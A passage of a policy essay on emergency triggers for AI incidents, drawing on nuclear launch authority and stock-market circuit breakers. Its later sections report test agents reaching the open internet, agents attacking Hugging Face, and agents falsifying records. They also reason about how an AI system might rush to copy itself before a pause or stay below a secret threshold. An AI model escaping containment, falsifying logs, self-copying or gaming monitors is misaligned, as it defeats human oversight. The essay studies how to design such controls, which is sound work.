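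A common unit would let outsiders compare companies, and it would cover kinds of attack missing from every list of capabilities. But the method depends on poor estimates of its inputs. It uses a figure of $500 billion for the world's annual cybercrime damage, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It has no figure for biological weapons because there was too little evidence to propose one. The method could help a regulator set thresholds over several months, but a duty officer could not use it to determine whether an emergency had begun.

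### False alarms

A trigger that everyone understands can still go off too often. Suppose a monitor checks for a crisis every minute for ten years and gives a false positive once in a million checks. It will make about 5.26 million checks and raise about five false alarms. If one real crisis occurs in that time and the monitor catches it, the chance that any given alarm is genuine is 1 ÷ (1 + 5.26), or about 16 per cent.

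The table varies the assumptions, with one real crisis in ten years in every row.

| Monitoring | False alarms in ten years | Chance that an alarm is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Every minute, one error per million checks | 5 | 16% |
| Every second, one error per million checks | 316 | 0.3% |
| Every minute at 20 companies, one error per million checks | 105 | 0.9% |
| Every minute, one error per 100 million checks | 0.05 | 95% |

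Faster attacks make false alarms more frequent. An attack that takes seconds calls for a check every second, which produces sixty times as many false alarms as a check every minute if the error rate per check is the same.

An alarm that is usually false may still be worth acting on. In the first row, responding every time is worthwhile if the harm averted in the one real crisis is more than about five times the harm done by a needless response. Cutting a test network off from the internet for ten minutes easily meets that condition, but suspending a service that hospitals use may not. Lawmakers could therefore attach a loose trigger to a mild, reversible measure and require much stronger evidence for a severe one.

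Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how rare serious ones can be. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which a Claude model then reviewed. The review found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious, or one incident per 2.3 million flagged transcripts. Many of the flagged runs presumably had permission to be online, so these were not strictly false alarms. An earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the fourth incident, so the assumption that a monitor always catches the crisis is optimistic.

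### A trial that would test the wording

Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have classified their ten incidents differently. A trial could measure how much assessors differ. Twenty officials from different agencies, working separately, would read the same files on thirty incidents and say which parts of a trigger each incident met. The files would include real break-ins, harmless alerts, and invented cases unlike anything the trigger's drafters had in mind. The officials would first see only what responders knew in the first hour, and later the full record.

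The results would have to account for chance agreement. If two officials each say yes to half the files, they would agree on about half of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, they are 60 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Statisticians call this measure *kappa*.

If the officials agreed when given the full record but not when given the first-hour file, the problem would be detection, and redrafting would not fix it. If they disagreed about a few phrases, such as "structured testing", drafters could rewrite those phrases and run the trial again. Agreement that rose with each draft, even on the invented cases, would be good evidence for Hart's view. If agreement on the invented cases stayed near chance after several drafts, that would be stronger support for Schmitt's claim about foresight than he gave himself.

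## Nuclear launch authority as a test of whether speed requires one person's discretion

Even with a well-written trigger, someone may have only minutes to decide whether a crisis has met it. Launching nuclear weapons is the usual example of a decision that only one leader can make in time. In the United States the president has *sole authority* to order their use, which means that nobody else can lawfully order it and the president does not need anyone's consent. A missile from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about 15, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials have planned for this decision for decades, and enough of their papers are now public to check whether the short deadline is why one person has this authority.

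### From warning to launch

The table shows the timeline of an attack by long-range missiles. The times come from Knight-Boyle's *All the King's Weapons* (2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, and from Blair's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018).

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines | Almost at once |
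| Warning staff assess the data, and officials bring the president into a conference | Possibly within minutes of the launch |
| Ground radars detect the missiles in flight | About 10 minutes after the launch |
| The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president | As little as 30 seconds |
| The president decides | Six minutes or less in some high-threat situations |
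| The Pentagon's command centre checks the president's identity code and sends the order | One or two minutes |
| Crews fire the land-based missiles | As little as two minutes after they receive the order |
| Submarines fire | About 15 minutes after the order |

Nobody can recall a missile after launch. The time pressure comes mainly from *launch on warning*, the option of firing the land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. Blair estimates that all 400 could be launched within five minutes of the president's order, so a president who wanted to save them would have to decide by about minute 25. If officials wait for the radars at minute ten, they have 15 minutes left to assess the attack, assemble the conference, brief the president and get an answer. The Congressional Research Service reports a figure of under ten minutes for the president's share of the time, and the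 Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, says two or three at best.

### What planners settle beforehand

Other people have made most of the choices before the president is called. Years earlier, a president issued guidance on what nuclear strikes should achieve. Military planners then chose targets and matched weapons to them, and lawyers reviewed the results. The options go into a book, carried in a briefcase by an officer who stays near the president. Jimmy Carter found an early version too complicated, and planners cut it down to one that a former White House aide compared to a "Denny's breakfast menu". They keep it current, for example by removing Russian missile silos that no longer exist. They have also set the codes, the communications and the rules for launch crews in advance.

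The president still has to judge whether the warning is real, whether to strike or wait, which option to use, and whom to consult. The president can also reject all the prepared options and ask for a new plan. According to Knight-Boyle, Strategic Command can prepare a small new strike fairly quickly, but not one involving hundreds of weapons. In the most hurried case, the president can therefore only choose a prepared option or do nothing.

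A president with nuclear launch authority mostly lacks the freedom of Schmitt's sovereign to choose how to end an emergency. Launch authority is closer to a pre-authorized response, with a named official and prepared measures. But it requires no triggering event, so a president can order a launch when nobody has attacked.

Even so, it is debatable how free the decision is. Blair, a former missile launch officer, describes what insiders call "jamming" the president, or pressing for quick approval of retaliation. He quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, as saying that the procedures pushed presidents "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested, reply that the president can always wait, that officials have made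 the conference scripts more conversational, and that training now dwells less on a massive attack. Both accounts could be true, because a president may be legally free to wait and still find it very hard when a general has just spent 30 seconds explaining what will be lost by waiting.

### Sole authority is older than the deadline

President Truman took control of the bomb in August 1945. He had played little part in ordering the attack on Hiroshima, and Knight-Boyle thinks he wanted to prevent a general from causing more destruction. The National Security Council put presidential control in writing in 1948. That year the head of the bomber force said it could take up to five days to get a single bomber into the air. Congress could have met in that time, so speed can't have been the original reason for giving the decision to one person.

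When speed did become urgent, President Eisenhower spread the authority instead of concentrating it. By the 1950s the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, American warning systems were poor, and a president might not have been able to reach the forces in time. In 1956 Eisenhower allowed air defence units to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He then approved a broader *predelegation*, which authorizes subordinates in advance to act if the usual decision-maker cannot.

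Burr (2001) published the instructions in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. They allowed the top commanders of the bomber force and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others, to use nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on large American forces, if there was no time or no way to reach the president. This authority lasted only until the commanders could reach the president or a successor. A 1957 draft, summarized in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, also limited commanders to necessary weapons and required them to report immediately.

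Eisenhower edited the orders himself to prevent commanders from assuming the power to use nuclear weapons "through accident or misinformation", but the wording still left them a lot to interpret. A "major assault" in Europe did not have to be nuclear, so the commander there could have responded to a tank attack with nuclear weapons. In January 1961 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Other standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if China was not involved. In October 1968 every adviser at a White House meeting recommended changing those orders, and President Johnson did.

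Later presidents gradually took back the rest of the authority. The last formal predelegation seems to have ended in 1992, though submarine crews could technically still fire without a code from outside until 1997. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had come to see that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications had also reduced the benefits.

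This history counts against the view that speed requires a single decision-maker. The fastest arrangement had several decision-makers, and presidents went back to one because they wanted control. However, no commander ever used the predelegated authority, so we cannot know whether they would have used it well.

### Letters and a bunker

Britain prepares for the loss of its leader with instructions written in advance. Each new prime minister handwrites a *letter of last resort* to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines, and the letters stay locked in safes on board. A commander may open the letter only if an attack has destroyed the government and nobody with authority is left to give orders. According to published accounts, the letter may tell the commander to retaliate, hold fire, use personal judgment or join an ally's forces. When a prime minister leaves office,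 officials destroy the letters unread.

Britain gains time by using a weapon that can survive an attack. A submarine at sea is hard to find and does not have to fire before the enemy's missiles land, so the prime minister can take days over the letter and the commander can take days to act on it. But the prime minister must decide without knowing who will attack or why. The letter can avoid this problem by leaving the choice to the commander, which gives the discretion to a naval officer.

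The American Pershing II missiles due in Europe in the early 1980s could reach the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*. The Soviet Union developed a system called *Perimeter* to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes it as semi-automatic. Under conditions such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch special rockets, which would transmit firing orders to the missiles in their silos.

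Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was. Some early Western reports called it a doomsday machine. The journalist David Hoffman wrote that Soviet officials had considered a fully automatic version but chose the one with officers in the bunker. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter still existed, but Russia has released little about how it works now. If Hoffman is right, even a government that greatly feared losing its leaders wanted a person at the last step. But those officers would have had almost no information except what came through the system, so they would have had few grounds for refusing to launch.

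### Why nobody launched in 1979, 1980 and 1983

Warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening. The table covers the best-known cases.

| Date | What the system showed | Time | Why people doubted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, United States | A mass attack, including over 200 missiles from submarines | Doubts within a minute; judged false in under six | Satellites and radars were working and had detected nothing |
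| 3 and 6 June 1980, United States | Two submarine missiles, then 200 | Long enough for bomber crews to start their engines | The warning sensors showed nothing unusual |
| 26 September 1983, Soviet Union | Five American missiles | Minutes | The duty officer expected a real attack to be much larger, and radars had not confirmed it |

In November 1979 a test scenario got into the live display at NORAD, the US–Canadian warning command, and caused a false alarm. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him aboard, but the nuclear forces stayed where they were. In a memo attached to *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that people had used good judgment and that the system's design let them override the computer's mistakes. Another false alarm followed in June 1980, and the suspected cause was a faulty 46-cent chip.

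Robert Gates, later defense secretary, told a less reassuring story. The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard at three in the morning that 250 Soviet missiles were coming, and then that there were 2,200. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back. A minute before he was due to call Carter, his assistant William Odom rang to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive dates this to 9 November, although the story fits badly with Brown's account, in which officials saw no need for a conference that included the president. If the story is accurate, Brzezinski's judgment was no safeguard. A second set of sensors exposed the false alarm, and a program could have compared the two sets as well as a person could.

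The Soviet case is better evidence for human judgment. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, though no rule told him to think that way. His job was to report attacks, and his superiors would have decided whether to answer one, so The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes too far in crediting him alone with stopping a Soviet launch.

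There are also few cases to learn from. Two false alarms, on 3 October 1979 and in May 1980, bring the total to six. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that during the October alarm, Odom wondered how to use what he thought were his last "four or five minutes". Suppose each of the six cases had the same probability *p* of ending in a mistaken launch. The chance of avoiding a launch in all six is (1 − *p*)⁶, which stays above 5 per cent until *p* reaches about 39 per cent. Six escapes are therefore compatible with anything from a negligible risk to a very high one. The sample is also biased, because if a case had ended in nuclear war, there might be nobody left to record it.

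The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the same errors would have been more dangerous during a crisis, or if they had coincided with real Soviet tests. Real launches did cause alarm at least once. According to a memo held by the National Security Archive, a Soviet missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, and officers needed five minutes to determine that it had landed in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

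Chambers and colleagues find that officials identified every past false warning before a president had to decide anything. This record is reassuring about the staff, but it also means that no false warning has tested the president's sole authority to order a launch, which defenders say speed requires.

### Whether first use is ever rushed

The case for sole authority is strongest when an attack is already on its way. The Congressional Research Service notes that even people who want to limit the president's power mostly agree that there would be no time to ask Congress. Two-person control also has practical problems. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents over the previous decade, advisers often failed to join the emergency conference in time, and sometimes none of them did. Knight-Boyle points out that the second person might be dead, unreachable or unwilling to agree. After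 reviewing the alternatives, she concludes that sole authority may be the best way to control nuclear weapons while they exist, and she considers this a reason to abolish them.

The argument that speed requires sole authority is weaker for *first use*, which means using nuclear weapons before an enemy has. In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry argues that sole authority deprives Congress of its constitutional power to decide on war, and citizens of any say in killing on an enormous scale. She notes that Eisenhower considered using nuclear weapons over Taiwan in the 1950s and over Berlin in 1959. Those crises lasted weeks or months, long enough for Congress to have debated either of them.

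A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require congressional approval for first use of nuclear weapons. Another, from Representative Scott Peters, would require the defense secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order was valid and legal. Both were introduced in 2025 and neither is law. Blair supports limits on first use but worries that the Markey–Lieu bill could prevent a president from striking first if North Korea seemed about to fire. Chambers and colleagues describe cases in which a president might have minutes or hours to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch. An exception for imminent attack would cover such cases, though a president who wanted to strike would probably interpret "imminent" broadly.

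These exceptions are real but narrow. Defenders also say that an enemy who fears a prompt American strike is less likely to escalate. Congress might accept that argument, but it is about deterrence and does not show that Congress lacks the time to vote.

Extra time also gives other officials a chance to object. Kehler says that if a president had called him unexpectedly, he would have wanted to know why they were discussing nuclear weapons at all. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but this check works only near the top of the chain of command. Crews in underground bunkers know too little to judge whether an order is legal, and votes from two of a squadron's five crews are enough to launch its missiles. Weaver, a former Pentagon planner whom Knight-Boyle interviewed, worries less about a sudden order in peacetime than about an erratic president during a war, when almost any strike is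 easier to justify.

### Letting a machine decide

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier missiles might leave a president too little time to respond. They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct nuclear forces according to decisions made beforehand.

Taken this far, the argument from speed no longer supports giving one person discretion. A machine that responded to the NORAD display alone would have retaliated in November 1979 against 200 missiles that did not exist. Requiring confirmation from satellites and radars would have prevented that launch, but the machine's designers would have had to anticipate every other way the sensors could be wrong together.

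American law discourages the proposal but does not forbid it. In the defence act of December 2024, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This statement of policy carries no penalty, and it does not rule out AI in the warning systems that a president relies on. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later it was unclear whether either country had acted on the agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

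### What carries over to an AI emergency

An official facing an AI emergency may also have minutes to act on a warning that turns out to be false. Two nuclear practices would help. One is to require evidence from two independent sources, such as a network log and a report from the victim, before any drastic measure. The other is to give the decision-maker a short list of responses that engineers and lawyers have already checked, along with a code that proves an order is genuine.

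The differences matter more, because a company can restart a model that it shut down by mistake, while a mistaken launch may kill millions. Predelegation was too dangerous for nuclear weapons because one commander's error could have started a war. The same arrangement suits a duty engineer whose error would interrupt some customers' service for an hour, and stock exchanges go further by halting trading under a fixed rule. Lieu's two bills are consistent on this point, since they would let a single official order an AI shutdown but not start a nuclear war. An order to erase a model's only copy should be treated more like a launch. It should require a second person's agreement, and the government should not impose a deadline on itself.

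AI systems are also in private hands. A president can reach missile crews within minutes over dedicated lines, and the crews train to obey, but there is no such line to an AI company. Deterrence doesn't carry over well either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and a president's power to respond within minutes probably wouldn't have deterred them.

Exercises could test the remaining claim, that one leader with full discretion does better when time is short. The same staff would face a series of simulated warnings, some of them false, under three arrangements: a single leader, two leaders who must agree, and several deputies with written instructions. Observers would record how long each decision took, how often people acted on a false warning and how often they missed a real one. If only the single leaders decided in time, and they made no more mistakes than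 the others, the defenders of discretion would have a good case. If the deputies did as well, the need for speed would be a reason to write better instructions. For nuclear weapons, governments would have to use such exercises and secret records of past conferences. AI companies could also compare the results with their own incident logs, to see whether engineers who needed a senior manager's approval took longer to stop a system and whether the wait prevented any mistakes.

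## Financial circuit breakers as a test of whether a rule can act first

A stock exchange's *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically halts trading when prices fall by a set amount, without waiting for anyone to approve the halt. American exchanges have used such rules since 1988, so there is a long record of what happens when an automatic response comes before human deliberation.

### How a halt works

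The main American rule is based on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. If the index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops trading for another 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onward, the last 35 minutes before the close. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day.

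No step between measuring the index and halting trading requires human judgment. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote at the request of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, describes the process. The index provider issues a new value every second, and software compares it with the day's three trigger levels. When the index crosses one, the software sends a message and the exchanges stop trading.

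Individual stocks have separate limits. According to a US government guide for investors, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, exchanges block any trade outside a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5 to 20 per cent either way for most stocks, and further for very low-priced ones. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The band stops trades outside the limits immediately, and the pause gives people time to find out why the price moved.

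### Thirty years of revisions

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential task force concluded that the disorder itself had interrupted trading. It recommended that exchanges design halts in advance rather than depend on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". Trading would stop in a severe enough panic anyway, but a rule would let the exchanges choose when and how.

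The exchanges have changed the triggers several times since then, usually after the old ones had failed.

| In force from | Falls that halted trading | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 and 400 points on the Dow (then 12% and 19%) | The index rose, so the same number of points became a smaller fall |
| 1997 | 350 and 550 points (then 5.4% and 8.5%) | On 27 October 1997 the market closed early after a fall of about 7% |
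| 1998 | 10%, 20% and 30% | On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% without a halt |
| 2013 | 7%, 13% and 20% on the S&P 500 | No comparable failure in the four halts of March 2020 |

By October 1997, a 350-point fall in the Dow was a drop of only 4.54 per cent, and the index had fallen at least that much on 11 earlier days since 1945. Percentage thresholds solved that problem because they scale with the index. The AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million computing threshold is more like the old point thresholds because it does not adjust automatically.

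### Five seconds in May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, an automated program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is an S&P 500 futures contract traded on the Chicago exchange CME. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so it sold faster when others traded faster.

The two US market regulators reconstructed the next quarter of an hour in a joint report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*. By 2:45:28 buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1 per cent of the number that morning. CME's software detected that the waiting sell orders would push the price outside a preset range and paused trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and began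 to recover.

CME Group (2010) said that the pause led to the market's recovery. It had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports the claim, because the price had been falling for 13 minutes and stopped falling almost exactly then. One episode can't rule out that buyers would have returned anyway.

The pause covered only one product. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 other securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The market-wide breaker did not trigger because the Dow never fell the required 10 per cent, and a fall of that size after 2:30 p.m. would not have halted trading anyway. The original selling program continued until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

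At 2:45 nobody knew what was causing the crash, and the regulators took nearly five months to publish their explanation. Kirilenko and colleagues later examined the E-mini trades account by account and found that the most active high-speed traders had followed the same pattern as on the previous three days. The firms that usually bought from sellers until other buyers arrived never held more than about 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb the sale. The crash was therefore both fast and novel, the combination that best suits Schmitt's argument, yet a rule that did not depend on knowing the cause probably helped to end it.

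### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The broker Knight Capital had no such rule on the system that failed in August 2012. A technician had forgotten to copy new software to one of eight servers, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code no longer tracked whether an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

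Knight's systems had sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, but employees generally did not read such messages. Soon after the opening, senior staff noticed the unwanted shares piling up. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so the technology team tried to repair it while it kept trading. In one attempt, the team removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers fail in the same way.

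Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares were accumulating, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. The firm ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. At the average rate those positions grew, the account would have passed $2 million in less than a second. A limit that cut off the faulty system could have reduced the loss to a small fraction of what it was. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some of its strategies.

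The market-wide breaker did not help Knight. The firm was buying some stocks and selling others, and the S&P 500 barely moved that day.

### Four halts in March 2020

As Covid-19 spread in March 2020, the 7 per cent halt took effect on four days. The table gives each fall from the previous day's close.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
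| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The exchanges had not written the rule for a pandemic, but nobody had to decide whether a pandemic counted. More than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading on time. The slowest part of the system relied on people. CME staff heard the announcement on a conference call and halted related futures by hand about a minute late, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

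The Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Prices fluctuated less after trading resumed, and every stock in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, likewise reported that selling pressure eased. Both findings come from the exchanges or their industry group. A more serious weakness is that neither can show what would have happened without a halt. Three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, when prices are often at their most volatile and might have settled anyway.

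The halts also did not address the reasons for selling. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates to nearly zero on 15 March and announced a lending programme two days later. A 15-minute halt was far too short for such decisions, but it gave traders time to work out what they were willing to pay.

### Four trading days in China

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of January 2016. A 5 per cent rise or fall in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move stopped it for the rest of the day, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

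On Monday 4 January, the first halt began at about 1:13 p.m. (CFA Institute, *China’s Circuit Breaker*, 2016). Prices fell again when trading resumed, and the market soon closed for the day. On Thursday, it reached the 7 per cent limit after 14 minutes of trading (World Economic Forum, *What just happened to China’s stock markets?*, 2016). HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016) gives the closing time as 9:58 a.m.

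That evening the regulator suspended the breaker. A spokesman denied that the breaker was the main cause of the slump but said its negative effect had "outweighed its positive effect", as reported in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to steady the market and made prices slower to adjust to new information.

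Analysts blamed triggers that were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of about two percentage points would prevent anyone from selling until the next day. The 1997 American rule had much the same fault, and SEC staff had published a report on it in 1998.

### The rush to sell before a halt

In the *magnet effect*, traders rush to sell as a halt comes closer, and their selling makes the halt more likely. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) uses a mathematical model to show how this could happen. In the model, traders who fear being shut out trade sooner, which can make price swings larger. If the halt covers a main market and a smaller one, some traders move to the smaller one and make prices there less stable.

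A simple example shows why the length of the halt matters. Suppose an investor needs to sell today. Selling at once means accepting a price 1 per cent worse than usual. Waiting costs 0.2 per cent if the market stays open, but 5 per cent if it closes for the day. If *p* is the chance of closure, waiting is better only while

5*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) < 1,

which means while *p* is below one in six. Once the risk is higher than that, the investor sells immediately, and so does everyone in the same position. If the halt lasts only 15 minutes and costs the investor 1.5 per cent, the chance of a halt has to exceed 62 per cent before it makes sense to rush.

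Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a fuller model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*. It predicts that as prices approach the trigger, volatility rises sharply, trading increases, and large falls become more likely than large rises. The data they examined supported these predictions, but in the model a breaker could leave investors either better or worse off overall.

The Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt, at 7 or 13 per cent. On 11 March 2020 the index fell 6.07 per cent but did not reach 7 per cent, and on 16 March it stopped short of 13 per cent. This evidence is weak, because the index fell by 6 per cent on five days that month and also reached 7 per cent on four of them. A magnet effect would produce that pattern, though an ordinary panic could have done the same. Three of the halts also came so early in the day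 that traders had little time to rush. The group drew no conclusion about the 20 per cent trigger, where the effect should in theory be strongest because the market would close for the day.

Other research has not settled the matter. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks near their individual price ceilings. By one measure, the pull of the ceiling was six times as strong when the whole market was within 3 per cent of its own trigger. But Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, found the evidence still divided after nearly three decades. One reason, according to a British government review also called *Stock market circuit breakers*, is that halts are too rare to test reliably. Together, the theory and the Chinese case are still reason enough to avoid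 long halts with closely spaced triggers.

### What a halt leaves people to decide

A circuit breaker stops everyone from trading for a short time, then ends without a vote or an official's signature. It does not set prices or choose firms to rescue. This limited role makes it easier to write in advance than a full emergency plan, because the exchanges do not have to know what has gone wrong or what the government should do about it.

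People still have to use the time during a halt well, and the exchanges prepare for this with routines that Scarry would recognize as deliberation through habit. On each halt day in 2020, the New York Stock Exchange started a conference call with other exchanges and regulators before the index had fallen 7 per cent, and continued it until all stocks had reopened. The exchanges test the system four times a year. While preparing for a test in 2019, they found that they had different plans for reopening after a day-long closure, and they agreed on one procedure the following March.

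A pause achieves little when people do not use it, as in OpenAI's July incident. Rebuilding the damaged server interrupted the hacking test for about two days, far longer than a trading halt, but the agents were back on the open internet within a day of the test resuming.

### Finding something to measure

Exchanges can use a simple trigger because nearly every market panic shows up in prices, whatever its cause. AI has no equivalent measure. The amount of activity is a poor guide, because a model may do serious damage with a few actions while thousands of harmless agents are busy on the same network. Records can also be unreliable because some AI agents falsify them, whereas a trader has to risk a great deal of money to move a whole index.

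A limit inside one company, like the one Knight failed to connect, is more promising than a single index for all AI systems. Test agents that should have no internet access ought to make no outside connections, so a single connection could trigger a pause. Such a rule might have taken OpenAI's agents offline within seconds of their escape on 8 July, eleven days before the company's alert. The connection count would have to come from network equipment that the agents could not alter. In a public service whose agents are often online with permission, some outside connections are normal, so a sensitive trigger would soon cause false alarms.

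Even a later trigger would have helped. If the alert on 19 July had automatically paused the test runs, the agents would not have had another five and a half hours before the shutdown began. The only downside would have been a delay to a hacking test.

### When stopping does harm

Stock markets close every night and every weekend, so investors already know how to manage when they cannot trade. A hospital never closes, so if it relies on an AI model around the clock, its staff may have no recent practice working without one, and even a 15-minute pause could hurt patients.

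A milder measure could follow CME's five-second pause, which blocked trades but let people continue to enter and cancel orders. An AI service could keep answering questions while holding back any action that affects another system. Doctors could still read a model's summary of a patient's record, but a person would have to approve the model's output before any prescription was changed. This would not work for a power grid, where supply and demand must match from moment to moment and a delayed adjustment can cause a blackout. A grid operator would need an older control system ready to take over, and regulators could require one before allowing the operator to connect the model.

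The automatic end of a trading pause is also harder to copy for AI systems. A trading pause can work because new buyers arrive while it lasts. A pause brings no similar change to a group of AI agents, which would continue where they left off, as the selling program did in 2010. A paused test run should therefore stay stopped until an engineer restarts it. A service that hospitals use could resume automatically, with fewer permissions until someone has reviewed the incident.

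### Systems that expect the halt

An AI system that had information about a trigger might rush to finish before the halt, as a trader might. If it were searching through a company's files, the extra activity might set off the trigger sooner and limit the damage. But if it were copying itself to another computer, it might need only a few more minutes, and a later halt could not undo the copy. A rule against such copying would have to block the first attempt, as the price band blocks a bad trade.

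A more patient system might stay just below the trigger. This is a greater danger for AI than for markets, because many small sales still push down an index, while many small intrusions on different networks may never be counted together. Keeping the threshold secret would make this harder, but one strength of circuit breakers is that everyone knows the rule and can criticize it. Companies could publish the kind of measure they use and keep only the exact number confidential. They would also have to pause connected systems together, since an agent that lost access to one network might move to another, as the traders do in Subrahmanyam's model.

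### Trials before an emergency

Companies could begin by running proposed triggers on their stored logs. They would measure how soon after the first outside connection in July's incident each trigger would have started a pause, and count how many legitimate tasks it would have interrupted over months of ordinary work. They could then pause agents' actions for five minutes at random times, for customers who had agreed to it, and record what failed. Hospitals and grid operators should test pauses only in simulations at first.

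Another trial could test for a magnet effect by putting agents in a sealed network where they could cheat, and telling half of them what would trigger a pause. With 200 runs in each group, a rise in successful break-ins from 10 per cent to 20 per cent would be very unlikely to happen by chance. That would be a good reason to keep the threshold confidential.

The most important trial would involve the people who use the pause. Two groups of engineers would receive the same early warnings, including harmless ones and some like the alert of 27 June. One group would decide while the agents kept working, and the other would have a 15-minute pause. If the second group stopped more dangerous runs without abandoning more harmless ones, the pause would have improved their judgment as well as limited the damage. If both groups let the same dangerous runs continue, companies would need better training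 and clearer warnings before they could expect much from an automatic halt.

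## Whether emergency clauses restrain power or invite its abuse

Unlike a 15-minute halt in stock trading, an emergency clause gives someone authority they would not otherwise have, and they may keep it too long or use it for something else. Bjørnskov and Voigt report in *State of Emergency* that about nine in ten constitutions contain such a clause, and that half of the governments that had one used it during the Covid-19 pandemic. The table compares seven well-known cases.

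| Case | Who declares | Who can end it | How long it lasted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship, about 500–202 BC | A consul, usually at the Senate's request, named the dictator | The dictator, by resigning early | Six months at most | About ninety dictators, none of whom made himself ruler for life |
| Weimar Germany, Article 48, 1919–33 | The president | The president, or a majority of the parliament | No limit | Rule by decree from 1930, and the end of basic rights in 1933 |
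| India, 1975–77 | The president, on the prime minister's advice | The government | 21 months | More than 100,000 people detained without trial |
| France, Article 16, 1961 | The president | The president | Five months | The revolt collapsed within days, but the powers continued |
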